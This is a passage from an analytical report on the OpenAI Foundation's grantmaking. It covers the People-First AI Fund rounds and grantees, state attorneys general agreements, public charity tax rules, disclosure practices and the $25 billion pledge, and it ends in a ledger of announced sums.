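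By October 2026 the Foundation had awarded $100 million through the fund. It held two open rounds, and between those rounds its board picked six more recipients without an open call.

| | First open round | Board's picks | Second open round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application window | September 8 to October 8, 2025 | None | June 15 to July 15, 2026 |
| Awards announced | December 2025 | First half of 2026 | October 2026 |
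| Applicants | About 3,000 | None | 1,669 |
| Recipients | 208 | 6 | 163 |
| Total awarded | $40.5 million | $9.5 million | $50 million |
| Average grant | About $195,000 | About $1.6 million | About $307,000 |

### Who could apply

OpenAI's *A People-First AI Fund* (2025) limited the first round to public charities that worked mainly in the United States and had yearly budgets under $10 million, with a preference for budgets over $500,000. It excluded university centers and hospital departments, projects that operate under another charity's legal status, and groups that planned to pass the money on. Applicants didn't need to be using AI already, but their work had to fit one of three areas: teaching the public about AI, involving residents in how their communities use it, or widening access to good jobs. The areas no longer included community organizing, which the commission had placed high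 on its list.

The budget ceiling kept out institutions with large fundraising departments, but the preference for budgets above $500,000 put the smallest groups, many of which run on volunteers, at a disadvantage. The Foundation partly addressed this in the second round by admitting some community foundations and other organizations that make small local grants. The OpenAI Foundation's *Committing to communities* (2026) explains that these intermediaries can reach grassroots groups that large funders miss. The intermediaries had to accept closer supervision and could not receive unrestricted grants.

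For everyone else, the Foundation turned the $500,000 budget preference into a firm minimum, and it expected to favor budgets between $1 million and $8 million. It also changed the subjects for the second round to community support services (such as legal aid or help with disability benefits), arts and culture, and local journalism. AI literacy and job training no longer had their own categories.

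The 2026 application had five required questions, each to be answered in 300 words or fewer. Only one was about AI. The others covered the organization's work, its community's most urgent needs, its results over the past year and how it had earned local trust.

### Who chose, and how much they gave

In the first round, outside advisers reviewed the applications and the board made the final decisions, according to *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025), an Associated Press report in The Chronicle of Philanthropy. The report doesn't name the advisers. In 2026, the board again made the final decision on the size of each grant.

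About 7 percent of applicants received grants in 2025. Adam Hertzman, a consultant who helped one of them apply, had expected more competition given the large grants and simple form, and thought that few small and medium-sized nonprofits had heard of the call for applications. In 2026 the number of applicants fell by more than 40 percent, probably because the new subjects ruled many groups out, and the success rate rose to 9.8 percent, according to Granted AI, a website that lists funding opportunities.

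The Foundation planned to limit each 2026 grant to 10 percent of the recipient's yearly budget. If it kept to that limit, the average grant of $307,000 means that recipients' budgets averaged at least $3.07 million. The same calculation for 2025 gives at least $1.95 million, assuming the limit already applied. The money has therefore probably moved toward larger organizations, although the 2026 figure is less exact because the Foundation counted intermediaries' budgets differently.

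The board's six picks were different from the open-round grants in almost every way. The Foundation had reserved this money for organizations that were already doing ambitious work with AI, and five of the six work in health. OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* (2026) names them without giving individual amounts:

- Every Cure looks for new uses for approved drugs. Its software scores about 3,000 drugs against 18,500 diseases, which makes some 55 million possible pairs, far more than doctors could assess by hand.
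- Dollar For helps low-income patients apply to have their hospital bills forgiven. It had cleared over $150 million of debt for more than 47,000 people and wants to use AI to reach $1 billion.
- CareMessage sends health information and reminders by text message to low-income patients.
- OCHIN helps rural and community clinics adopt digital tools.
- The Manton Center at Boston Children's Hospital is building an AI assistant for reanalyzing unsolved cases of rare disease.
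- The Lenfest Institute for Journalism trains local reporters to use AI.

The Manton Center is part of a large hospital, so the rules of the open call would have excluded it. The board used these grants to fund AI projects with fairly clear targets, so someone could later check, for example, whether Dollar For reached its goal of a billion. Most of the 371 grants in the open rounds have no comparable target.

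### What four grantees did

The first 208 recipients included dance companies, newsrooms and community organizations, and few specialized in technology. Bloomberg also mentions mental health support for veterans.

The Three Rivers Young People's Orchestras in Pittsburgh received $90,000, equal to 10 percent of its budget. Its director, Lindsey Nova, told the Associated Press that she was shocked to get the grant. The organization already used ChatGPT for drafting and had proposed to study whether it could develop two apps. One would record rehearsals and let the conductor attach comments to specific passages for the young musicians to review at home.

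In Jackson, Mississippi, Springboard Opportunities works with mothers who live in affordable housing. AI for Non Profits Network's *Weekly Briefing 07/21*, a newsletter for charity leaders, reports that some people in Springboard's focus groups were using AI tools and some had come to depend on them. Springboard is teaching families what these systems are, what information they collect and how to avoid being exploited by them, and has decided not to build anything yet. The project could succeed even if every family ended up using AI less.

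The newsletter describes another grantee, unnamed, that won its grant with a plan for a tool to guide clients through services. It spent the first six months training staff, talking with its board and forming new partnerships, and didn't work on the tool. It explained the change openly when it applied for a second grant.

Community Connections, which received $494,000 in the second round, helps more than 1,500 people a year in five rural Colorado counties get long-term care through Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes or disabilities. Its staff type the same information into several government systems that don't connect to each other. Its chief executive, Tara Kiene, writes in The Pagosa Springs Sun's *Community Connections awarded $494,000 OpenAI Foundation grant to pioneer AI innovation* (2026) that it will look into automating some of this paperwork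 and building an assistant that answers staff questions about the rules. It may also build a website where clients can speak instead of type, or read simplified text. Of the four, this project best fits the fund's name. These were still plans when Kiene wrote about them, two weeks after the award.

### Why unrestricted money matters

Small nonprofits often raise money one project at a time. A project grant might pay for a new class but not for the bookkeeper, the rent or the weeks that staff spend learning a new system, so an organization can have several such grants and still struggle to make payroll. Unrestricted money can be spent wherever the shortage is, and it lets a group change its plans. With a project grant, the organization that put off its client tool would probably have had to ask the funder's permission or build something it no longer thought its clients were ready for.

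Technology companies have more often offered nonprofits their products than money. AI for Non Profits Network's *Weekly Briefing 12/09* praised the fund for paying for the work of putting AI to use instead of offering free credits. It cited a 2025 survey in which 84 percent of nonprofits that rely on AI named funding for this kind of capacity as their main obstacle. Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, gives nonprofits trained staff, AI tools and grants through Claude Corps, a $150 million program, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review. The OpenAI Foundation told applicants in 2026 that it could not provide free accounts or credits.

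The disadvantage for the funder is that it can't easily tell what its grant achieved. Suppose a theater uses its grant to pay the rent, then spends the rent money it saved on training its staff in AI. The accounts show that the grant paid for rent, but in effect it paid for the training, which the theater might have found money for anyway. The effect of a grant worth 10 percent of one year's budget can also be too small to distinguish from the normal variation in a charity's results.

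The Foundation has asked grant recipients for little information. They may have to join "light-touch check-ins" or send short updates. Those that applied again in 2026 had to describe, in up to 400 words, what the first grant had achieved. The question is reasonable, but applicants had an incentive to answer it favorably because they were seeking more money.

### Evidence of effect

No evaluation of the fund as a whole has been published. The closest is *Building in the Open*, a July 2026 paper based on three recorded discussions among 16 first-round grantees, fewer than one in 12 of the total. AI for Non Profits Network summarizes six findings. Groups often began by building the wrong thing because the people they served, and sometimes their own boards, didn't yet know what AI was. Problems with trust delayed projects more than problems with technology did. One participant had pushed AI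 training too early in a community that trusted the organization, which visibly damaged its reputation, though people slowly came back. The grantees also thought that hours saved was a poor measure of success, and that projects went better when the people they were meant to serve helped design them.

These lessons are useful for the next group of grantees, and charities don't usually volunteer stories like the one about lost trust. But the paper can't show what the money changed, because it doesn't compare the grantees with groups that received nothing, and the 16 chose to take part. The convener, Whitelabel.ai, also sponsors the newsletter and builds software for at least two of the grantees. The paper reports that nonprofits are moving from buying ready-made platforms toward tools built close to their own work, a finding that favors Whitelabel.ai's business because the company builds such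 tools.

The Foundation's own examples need similar care. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026), which announced the second round, reports that the Rural Opportunity Institute in North Carolina used AI in its back office and helped partner schools double their Medicaid revenue and triple the number of students getting mental health services. These results are impressive if the figures are right, but they came before this grant and help explain why the Foundation chose the institute.

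The Foundation could test the grants' effects better without restricting how groups spend the money. It has recent accounts from the 2026 applicants, about 1,500 of which it turned down. If its reviewers scored the applications, it could compare groups that narrowly won with groups that narrowly lost, and see after two or three years which were in better financial health and serving more people. This would not show what any one grant paid for, but it would give a fair idea of whether the grants helped.

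### Goodwill and public relations

OpenAI was suspected of buying goodwill among nonprofits before the fund existed, and the timing of the first round strengthened that suspicion. OpenAI took applications while the attorneys general of California and Delaware were still reviewing its restructuring, and the window closed 20 days before the recapitalization. During those 20 days, about 3,000 nonprofits were waiting to hear whether they would receive money. They were free to speak, and there is no evidence that OpenAI asked them to stay silent, but they had an obvious reason not to sign a letter of protest while they waited.

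On the other side, the commission had asked for fast help, and waiting for the regulators would have delayed the fund. The Foundation announced the awards only after the recapitalization, when it no longer needed the approvals. It then ran a second round in 2026, though it could have stopped at $50 million if its only aim had been to get through the review. Goodwill could still have been useful to it, however, because the coalition of critics was asking California to reopen its agreement with OpenAI just weeks before the second round began.

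The list of grantees drew scorn on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to work out which charities do the most good for the money. Larks (2025), in *The OpenAI Foundation has announced its first round of grants*, could find no real criterion for the choices except spreading the money over as many politicians' constituencies as possible. Erich Grunewald replied that it was the most "PR-optimized" list of donations he had ever seen, though he added that many of the charities did some good and meant well. Another commenter suggested counting the grants as marketing.

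The second round does not fit the claim about constituencies well. Its 163 grants went to 35 states and Washington, D.C., and a funder trying to please politicians everywhere would hardly have left out 15 states when it had enough grants to reach them all. A national call for local groups would also tend to produce a wide spread. A commenter called LeahC raised a more specific concern, that several recipients already worked with partners of OpenAI such as Microsoft. LeahC could not tell whether this was deliberate or whether those groups had just heard about the call in time. Hertzman's remark that few nonprofits knew of the call makes the second explanation plausible.

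The Foundation answers the marketing charge mainly by calling the fund "product-agnostic." Grantees may use any AI tool or none, and the 2026 call promised that an applicant's choice of AI provider would not affect its chances. Together with the refusal to hand out credits, this makes the fund a poor way to sell ChatGPT directly. But applicants in 2026 had to show a "genuine interest" in exploring AI, so a food bank that wanted nothing to do with the technology would have struggled to win a grant, even though it could have spent the money as it liked. The policy does not answer the charge of public relations, because a grant can improve a company's reputation whatever software the recipient uses.

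Another complaint is that the money is spread too thinly. AI for Non Profits Network wondered whether $50 million could make a difference to the whole sector or would mainly signal that such funding ought to exist. Each grant lasts one year, and the Foundation has warned recipients not to expect another. In the second round it favored new recipients and funded only a few earlier ones again. This spreads the benefit but fits poorly with the commission's wish for long commitments to trusted groups. A grant worth a tenth of a recipient's annual budget can pay for a pilot or a temporary post, but someone else must then fund its continuation. Larger grants to fewer groups would ease the problem, and the second round moved partly in that direction.

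The restriction to the United States is harder to reconcile with a mission to benefit all of humanity. Nick Laing, another commenter on the forum, guessed that global health charities were doing 10 to 1,000 times as much good as most of the American groups on the list. He didn't show how he got those numbers, but the same money usually does go much further in a poor country. The Foundation has since begun to fund work abroad through other programs, including a $50 million global call with the Rockefeller Foundation in October 2026, so the objection now applies more to this fund than to the Foundation's giving as a whole.

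The fund has at most a loose connection to artificial general intelligence. The Foundation argues that people should help shape how their communities use AI, and that they will do so through local organizations they already trust. Springboard's classes in Jackson fit that argument well. The argument is harder to apply to the Nashville Jazz Workshop, which plans to make its concert archive searchable and explore an AI companion for people new to jazz.

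## Legal oversight and public disclosure of the spending

The Foundation can make a grant such as the one to the Nashville Jazz Workshop without outside approval. The attorneys general of Delaware and California can sue directors who neglect their legal duties. The Internal Revenue Service can penalize insiders who profit improperly from the charity and can end its tax exemption. Neither the attorneys general nor the tax agency has a general power to make the Foundation give more or choose better causes.

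### What the attorneys general obtained

The recapitalization gave both states unusual bargaining power because OpenAI needed them not to object. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened her review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and financial analysts to help with the talks. Her spokesperson told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the state seldom intervenes this way and that such cases usually involve nonprofit hospitals. The attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) identifies them in this case as "all of humanity".

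Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection on October 28, 2025. Bonta's separate agreement with OpenAI, for California, is dated October 27. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain, a group of critics, counts 20 concessions in the two documents. It considers the outcome much better than OpenAI's first plan but still contrary to the charitable mission.

Most of the concessions concern safety and control of the company. The table covers the clauses of the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) that affect the charity's money or independence.

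| Clause | What OpenAI agreed to | What it means for the grants |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The Foundation's directors owe duties to the Foundation, its mission and the public | Restates existing law |
| 6 | The board must see that the Foundation carries out its charitable purpose | Rules out spending on other purposes but sets no amount |
| 13 | The company must supply staff, technology and services that the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge | Makes programs cheaper to run |
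| 14 | Within a year, one director besides the safety committee's chair must sit only on the Foundation's board | Adds one grant decision-maker with no vote at the company |
| 16 | OpenAI must have strong conflict-of-interest policies, and the company must have independent audit, pay and nominating committees | The committees oversee the company, not the grants |
| 17 | The company must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year | The Foundation has no matching duty |
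| 18 | Members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year | Gives officials a regular chance to ask about grants, in private |
| 19 | The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to certain major changes | Grants and sales of ordinary shares are not on the list |
| 20 | The Foundation must pay for experts who help Bonta review those changes | Does not cover a review of grants |
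| 21 | Directors who sit on both boards must take yearly training in their duties | The company's chief compliance officer helps to give it |

Clause 19 requires notice of a change of control of the company, a change to its mission, a weakening of the Foundation's special voting rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California. Notice gives Bonta time to object or go to court, but the clause doesn't give him a veto.

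Clause 13 is probably the most useful to the grant programs. A disease research program could use the company's most advanced models without paying for them. If the company and the Foundation disagree about what the Foundation needs, the Foundation's board decides. Delaware obtained a similar commitment. But the programs may come to rely on the company's staff and products.

OpenAI appears to have met the deadline in clause 14 with only weeks to spare. Not For Private Gain (2026) reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had still not named the second director, and Paul Christiano was appointed that month. California's text calls for a "current" director, which Christiano was not when the parties signed, but Delaware's summary of its own condition has no such wording.

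Neither state's published terms set a minimum level of giving, name causes, or require the Foundation to publish its grants or sell any shares. Clause 6 describes the Foundation's assets in California as benefiting the people of California, but doesn't reserve any of the money for them. California's agreement doesn't mention the $25 billion pledge and excludes any promise outside its text, so Bonta can't use it to enforce the pledge.

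These gaps can reasonably be defended because the two officials were reviewing a corporate transaction. Many people would also object to elected prosecutors choosing a charity's causes, but the officials could have required a minimum payout or a public list of grants without doing so. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that experts and advocates thought details of the deal could revive worries about misuse of charitable tax exemptions.

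### How it qualifies as a public charity

Schedule A, an attachment to Form 990, lists the exceptions that let a charity avoid private foundation status. Churches, schools and hospitals qualify because of what they do, regardless of who funds them. Other charities can qualify because of where their money comes from or because they support another public charity.

OpenAI's return for 2024 almost certainly relies on the exception for charities that get a substantial part of their support from the public, in section 170(b)(1)(A)(vi) of the code. It contains a completed calculation for that exception and leaves the sections for the main alternatives blank. The calculation, called the public support test, has four steps:

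1. Add up five years of donations. From 2020 to 2024 the nonprofit received $7,693,730.
2. Subtract whatever any single donor gave above 2 percent of total support, which in this case was about $177,000. The nonprofit subtracted nothing.
3. Add investment income, such as interest, to find total support. The nonprofit had $1,175,096 of it, which made a total of $8,868,826.
4. Divide public support by total support. The result was 86.75 percent, and the passing mark is one third.

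An organization that received only $4,433 in donations in 2024 could pass easily because the test combines five years, and 2020 and 2023 supplied more than 99 percent of the donations. The test also measures the mix of income rather than the amount. A charity with $900 in small gifts and $100 in interest would score 90 percent.

The Foundation's huge wealth barely affects the result, because neither a rise in the value of its shares nor a profit from selling them counts as support. Dividends and interest do count.

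The second step, in which no donor exceeds the 2 percent limit, is the most surprising part of the return. It means that either at least 44 donors shared the $7.7 million, or the large gifts came from sources exempt from the limit, namely governments and other publicly supported charities. The return doesn't show which. A wealthy person's gift can also be exempt if it passes through a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which the donor recommends grants.

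Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit tax scholar at UCLA, believes the Foundation still qualifies. The 2024 result supports her view, because a charity that passes in one year keeps its status for the next. But the score had fallen from 98.78 percent a year earlier, when the five-year period still included the $33.6 million donated in 2019. The roughly $5 million donated in 2023 will drop out after the 2027 return.

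Selling shares could cause problems with the public support test sooner. Suppose the Foundation sold $1 billion of shares in 2027 and held the cash for a year at 4 percent interest. The sale wouldn't count in the calculation, but the $40 million of interest would, and without large new donations the Foundation's score would fall to about 11 percent. A charity that scores between 10 percent and one third can still qualify if it shows other signs of public support, such as active fundraising or a board that represents the community. The Foundation could also avoid the problem by paying the cash out quickly.

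### What private foundation rules would change

If the Foundation lost its public charity status, four main rules would affect it. "Insiders" in the table means directors, major donors, their families, and businesses in which they own a large share.

| | Private foundation | The OpenAI Foundation now |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly payout | About 5 percent of investment assets | No minimum |
| Business holdings | Usually no more than 20 percent of a company's voting stock, counting insiders' shares | No limit |
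| Deals with insiders | Almost all sales, loans and leases banned, even at a fair price | Allowed on fair terms |
| Tax on investment income | 1.39 percent | None |

The payout would exceed $8 billion a year at the 2025 valuation. The rule excludes assets that a foundation uses directly in its charitable work, so the Foundation's lawyers could argue that shares in a company with a charitable mission qualify. This would be hard to defend because the Foundation also describes the shares as the source of funding for its grants.

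The limit on business holdings would do the most damage, because the Foundation would have to give up most of the control that the attorneys general had just protected. The limit measures voting stock by the power to elect directors, and the Foundation alone appoints the company's whole board. In 2018, Congress made an exception for foundations that own all of a business's voting stock, with the food company Newman's Own in mind. But the exception also requires that all of the business's profits go to charity and that most of the foundation's directors come from outside the business, and OpenAI meets neither condition.

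The ban on self-dealing by private foundations would probably change less than critics hope. As a public charity, the Foundation may deal with an insider at a fair price, and the IRS can penalize an insider who gets more than a fair price. OpenAI reported no excess benefit of this kind in 2024. A private foundation couldn't make most of these deals even at a fair price, and the ban can also cover deals made through a business the foundation controls. But the ban wouldn't automatically make the company an insider, and it wouldn't stop the Foundation from supporting a charity that buys ChatGPT.

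The investment tax is small by comparison. If the Foundation sold $1 billion of shares and nearly all of the price was profit, it would owe about $14 million.

One argument for applying these rules is that the Foundation resembles the family foundations that helped prompt them more than it resembles a hospital or the Red Cross, since nearly all its wealth comes from one business. Congress adopted most of the rules in 1969, partly because wealthy families were using foundations to keep control of companies while giving little to charity. The public support test is also based on the idea that broad donations show many people have a reason to watch a charity, and $7.7 million over five years is weak evidence of that for a body worth $167 billion.

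Don Howard, who leads the California-based James Irvine Foundation, told the Chronicle of Philanthropy that the first $40.5 million round was "an embarrassingly small amount of money" given OpenAI's resources. The Chronicle also quoted advocates who feared that other technology companies would copy the model.

However, the full set of rules would end nonprofit control of the company, which most of the same critics fought to keep. A 5 percent payout could also force the Foundation to sell private shares at a bad time, or to give away billions through a staff too new to choose grants well. A charity can control a large business and still be a serious funder. For example, the Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark controls pharmaceutical companies and funds research with the proceeds. But the Chronicle notes that the Danish foundation has a fully independent board and makes large, predictable grants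 every year.

Congress could set a payout rule for very large public charities that control a company, without limiting their business holdings. It could base the payout on the average value of the shares over several years and phase it in as the charity's staff grows. The Foundation's board could also adopt such a rule voluntarily. The rule would address the complaint about hoarding while letting the Foundation keep control of the company, and it seems a better fit than either the present rules or full private foundation status.

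### What the tax return shows, and when

A charity's Form 990 is due in mid-May of the following year, and the IRS grants a six-month extension on request. Altman signed the 2024 return on the last day of the extension. The valuation in the 2025 return was 11 months old when *The New York Times* reported it, and the newspaper wrote that the figure had almost certainly increased since then, according to the extract in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

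The delay in reporting makes it hard to follow current giving. For example, the amount for each of the board's six People-First picks may not appear in a tax return until November 2027.

Once a charity's tax return is available, it lists each U.S. organization that received more than $5,000, with the amount and a few words on the purpose. For foreign recipients, it gives regions instead of names. It doesn't include the board's reasons for choosing a recipient or the results of the grant. It shows the total the charity still owes to grantees but doesn't break this down by recipient, so readers can't easily tell whether a grant has been paid or only approved. Public charities can also keep their donors' names private.

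The return also shows that in 2024 the eight directors other than Altman each received between $53,494 and $143,702, all of it from related organizations rather than the nonprofit. OpenAI still counted all eight as independent, which the IRS definition allows because it makes an exception for ordinary directors' fees.

The Foundation's running costs are harder to determine. OpenAI's 2024 return confirms that related organizations performed services for the nonprofit and shared facilities with it, but gives no value for either. The California agreement now requires the company to provide free help, so the Foundation's accounts could make its grantmaking look much cheaper than it is.

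### What else it publishes

Apart from the tax return, the public learns about the spending mostly from the Foundation's announcements. The Foundation can name grantees there months before they appear on the return, but it doesn't always give amounts. In response to a question on the 2024 form about how the nonprofit made its governing documents, conflict-of-interest policy and financial statements available, OpenAI answered, "No documents available to the public except as required by law."

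The OpenAI Foundation has a conflict-of-interest policy. Directors and officers fill in a disclosure form every year, and the board's audit committee oversees the process. Outsiders can't read the policy or learn whether a director has ever stayed out of a vote on a grant. The foundation keeps records of its board meetings, but the law doesn't require it to publish them.

The 2024 accounts had no independent audit. An outside accountant compiled or reviewed them, which involves much less checking. California requires an audit when a charity takes in $2 million or more in a year, apart from government money. The nonprofit took in well under that in 2024, though its 2023 return shows receipts of $5.4 million. It probably reached the threshold again in 2025, since it gave away far more that year than it had at the start. If so, California law gives the public a right to inspect the audited accounts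 within nine months of the end of the year.

Charity Navigator, which rates charities, gives the organization zero for public disclosure of its tax form and full marks for several other practices, including its record-keeping policy. Anyone can still read its past returns on ProPublica, and a charity must provide recent returns on request.

The Gates Foundation discloses considerably more. It publishes audited accounts every year and has a searchable database on its website that gives the recipient, purpose, amount, date and length of each grant. As a private foundation, it must also file a different tax return, Form 990-PF, which separately lists the grants it has paid and those it has approved for later payment. Like most US foundations, it keeps its board minutes private.

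The OpenAI Foundation could publish a similar grant database without any change in the law. It already has to collect most of the information for its tax return, so the extra cost would be small. It would have good reasons to withhold some details, such as the location of a laboratory that works with dangerous viruses, but these would affect few grants.

### Who can sue

A bad grant is rarely illegal, because courts usually defer to charity directors who considered a decision carefully and had no personal stake in it. Anyone challenging the Foundation's spending would need evidence of something worse than a bad outcome, such as money going to a director's business or to a purpose outside the mission.

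Very few people can sue over the Foundation's spending. The attorneys general can, and a director can usually sue over misconduct by other directors. In some nonprofits the members can sue as well, but the Foundation's only members are its directors, who also elect the board. A rejected grant applicant generally has no claim, and neither does an ordinary member of the public, even though the Foundation's mission is to benefit everyone.

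Donors usually can't sue either, unless they attached enforceable conditions to their gifts. Elon Musk, an early donor, sued over the restructuring and sought $134 billion in damages, according to the Chronicle, but he did not challenge the foundation's choice of grants.

Other outsiders have to persuade an official to act. In California, the attorney general can also let a private party sue in the state's name. When nonprofits and labor groups petitioned Attorney General Bonta in April 2025 to protect OpenAI's charitable assets, OpenAI replied in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition advanced "serious misconceptions". The petitioners had no right to make Bonta say publicly which account he accepted.

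The California agreement didn't widen this group. Its only parties are the Foundation and the attorney general, and disputes between them go to a court in San Francisco. Bonta's decision not to object depends on the accuracy of what OpenAI told him, and he reserved all his other legal rights. But both sides must consent in writing to end the agreement.

A lack of money may limit what regulators can do. In *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, Aprill and Chan Loui warned that the "depleted budgets of state and federal regulators" would make it hard for them to intervene effectively. The reimbursement clause in California's agreement applies only to major changes that require notice, so the state would have to fund a long investigation of the grants from its own budget.

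No bill or official inquiry in 2026 appears to have targeted how the Foundation spends its money. Outside groups did apply pressure, but mainly on other matters. This included appeals by the Eyes on OpenAI coalition and its leaders to Bonta and the federal securities regulator. In its September review, Not For Private Gain acknowledged that the Foundation had made progress on its philanthropy, "if perhaps slowly". The group found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although the Foundation had hired several people for grantmaking. The group also listed eight topics for the company's first annual report on the mission, none of which concerned the grants.

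## From the $25 billion pledge to a first billion in grants

On October 28, 2025, the day the recapitalization closed, Taylor announced that the Foundation would start with a "$25B commitment across two areas". The first was health and curing diseases, where he expected the Foundation to begin with open health datasets and money for scientists. The second was "technical solutions to AI resilience", which he compared to the cybersecurity that protects power grids, hospitals and banks.

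### What the pledge left open

Taylor gave no timetable for the $25 billion, as Beaty (2026) noted in the Associated Press article *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*. The Foundation could keep the promise by giving $5 billion a year for five years or $1 billion a year for 25. In June 2026, Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* only that it would spend the money "in the years ahead".

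Taylor also didn't divide the money between the two areas, and publications made their own assumptions about the split. Digital Health Insights, a trade publication, treated the whole $25 billion as a commitment to health and expected the healthcare industry to gain from the resilience work as well. The technology newsletter *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out* (Heath, 2026) described it as a $25 billion bet on AI resilience. Taylor's announcement doesn't rule out a split close to either description.

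The pledge is also not binding. When a US charity makes an unconditional promise to a particular recipient, it has to record the full amount as a debt, and the recipient may be able to enforce it. The $25 billion has no named recipients, and California's agreement with OpenAI does not include it, so the Foundation would mainly risk embarrassment if it gave only half.

It is also unclear what kind of spending counts toward the pledge. Taylor later wrote of plans to "invest", and the Foundation's economic program covers "direct work" as well as grants. If the Foundation counts its own projects and staff, it could reach the total while giving less to others.

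Some of this vagueness was sensible in October 2025. The Foundation had almost no staff, and nearly all its wealth was in shares it couldn't easily sell. Any split between disease research and AI resilience would have been a guess. Jeff Bezos also set no deadline when he pledged $10 billion for climate and nature in February 2020, though his Earth Fund later chose 2030. The OpenAI Foundation now has program heads who could propose a schedule, so the vagueness is harder to justify.

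### The plan for the first billion

On March 24, 2026, Taylor named four areas in which the Foundation planned to invest at least $1 billion over the next year: life sciences and curing diseases, jobs and economic impact, AI resilience, and community programs. Only part of this would count toward the $25 billion pledged in October, because that pledge didn't cover jobs or community programs.

Press accounts described the plan imprecisely. The Next Web described the whole $1 billion as an early installment of the $25 billion. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Nonprofit Names Leaders, Aims to Spend $1 Billion in 2026* (2026) gave the deadline as the end of 2026, but Taylor's wording allows until March 2027. The headline of Beaty's Fortune article suggested that all the money would go toward addressing job losses.

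The list of programs kept changing over the following months. In the first half of 2026, the OpenAI Foundation repeated the $1 billion promise but replaced "community programs" with "additional programs to be announced". Around June, its home page still showed only the two programs from the October pledge, with the People-First AI Fund below them. That summer, Makanju introduced a program in *AI for Civil Society and Philanthropy* to help nonprofits use AI in services such as health care. When the foundation advertised for staff in August, it listed life sciences, AI resilience and civil society among its areas, and those three are now its main programs.

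Jobs were no longer on the list, even though Siddarth and Zaremba had committed an initial $250 million to the subject in late May, in *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*. That is the largest sum the Foundation has announced for a single program since March. A week later, Zaremba, who heads AI resilience, said that AI's economic effects were part of the wider resilience agenda but were large enough to need their own program. The Foundation may since have merged that program back into resilience.

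A foundation only months into large-scale giving can be expected to rearrange its programs. How the Foundation classifies them also affects how much it still owes on its pledge. The $250 million may count toward the $25 billion only if jobs are part of AI resilience.

A similar question applies to the $100 million that Makanju's program committed to the Common Health Coalition for work that begins with getting hepatitis C patients treated. In October 2025 Taylor described the health half of the pledge as covering "faster diagnostics, better treatments, and cures", which would fit this grant. But by March he had renamed that half "Life Sciences" to emphasize biology and medical research, and the hepatitis C money came from a different program.

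### The people hired to spend it

Taylor named five senior hires in March. Jacob Trefethen, who runs the life sciences program, came from Coefficient Giving, where he had overseen more than $500 million in science and health grants. Coefficient is a major funder of the effective altruism community, which Beaty notes has sometimes clashed with OpenAI over the future of AI. Within six months, Trefethen's first two programs at the Foundation totaled at least $225 million, nearly half of what he had overseen at Coefficient.

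Wojciech Zaremba, one of OpenAI's founders, spent more than a decade there before moving to the Foundation in March to lead AI resilience. According to Heath, he ran OpenAI's early robotics work and started the team that shapes its models' personality. He bought a memoir by William Foege, an epidemiologist who worked on the smallpox eradication campaign, for guidance in his new job.

Anna Makanju, previously OpenAI's vice president of global impact, joined in mid-April to lead the civil society program. Robert Kaiden, the chief financial officer, had worked at the accounting firm Deloitte, at Twitter and at the travel company Inspirato. Jeff Arnold, the director of operations, was an early member of OpenAI and had held senior jobs at Oracle and Dropbox.

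Three of the five had therefore worked at OpenAI, and Trefethen is the only one whose announced background is in awarding grants. Zaremba's technical knowledge should help him judge research on AI models, but a grantmaker also needs the separate skill of judging whether an outside organization can use the money well.

Taylor also announced a search for an executive director to oversee the grantmaking. The OpenAI Foundation's list of announcements through mid-October includes three new board members but no executive director. The vacancy matters more as the programs grow, because someone has to decide whether the next $50 million would do more for Alzheimer's research or for biosecurity. Until the Foundation fills the job, the board presumably makes that choice, and most of its members have other work.

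The Foundation gives no exact headcount. The jobs it advertised in August included a head of talent, a head of the Alzheimer's program, and chiefs of staff for life sciences and AI resilience. It also wanted a head of grant operations to build the systems needed "to make grants at a new scale", although it had already announced more than $300 million in grants awarded or being finalized since March.

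### Who decides, and who can apply

The board approves the People-First grants, but the Foundation has published much less about how grants are approved in its larger programs, including whether a program head can award one below a certain size without a board vote. In *AI for Alzheimer's*, Trefethen thanks outside scientific reviewers for helping shape the program's initial strategy. He doesn't name them or say whether they assessed individual grants, which would be a more demanding check than advising on strategy.

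Most of the money has gone to organizations that the Foundation appears to have approached itself. Its two open People-First rounds awarded $90.5 million to 371 groups. The grants it arranged without an announced open call total at least $464 million, about five times as much, including some that were still being finalized when the Foundation described them.

This approach has advantages for scientific research. A specialist may already know which few laboratories can do a particular experiment, and an open competition would make hundreds of others write proposals with little chance of success. But an able researcher whom the staff have never met may have no way to be considered. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) partly addresses this by describing the kinds of data the Foundation wants to fund, so that researchers can see where they might fit. Siddarth and Zaremba have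 also promised open calls in the economic program.

The OpenAI Foundation's newest open call is a $50 million joint call with the Rockefeller Foundation for improving city services with AI. An affiliate of the Rockefeller Foundation (2026) manages the call and makes the grants, which range from $500,000 to $2 million, according to Nonprofit Brief's *Cities Deliver AI Grants* (2026). This lets the OpenAI Foundation use an experienced grantmaker's staff while it hires its own.

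### A ledger of the announcements

The table lists the main sums the Foundation has announced since the recapitalization. "Finalizing" means the Foundation had chosen recipients or was settling terms but had not completed the awards.

| Date | Purpose | Sum | Stage when announced | Part of the $25 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 28, 2025 | Health and AI resilience | $25 billion | Pledge | Yes |
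| December 2025 | People-First, first open round | $40.5 million | Approval | No |
| March 24, 2026 | All programs, over one year | At least $1 billion | Pledge | Partly |
| April 2026 | Alzheimer's research | More than $100 million | Finalizing | Yes |
| First half of 2026 | People-First, board's picks | $9.5 million | Approval | No |
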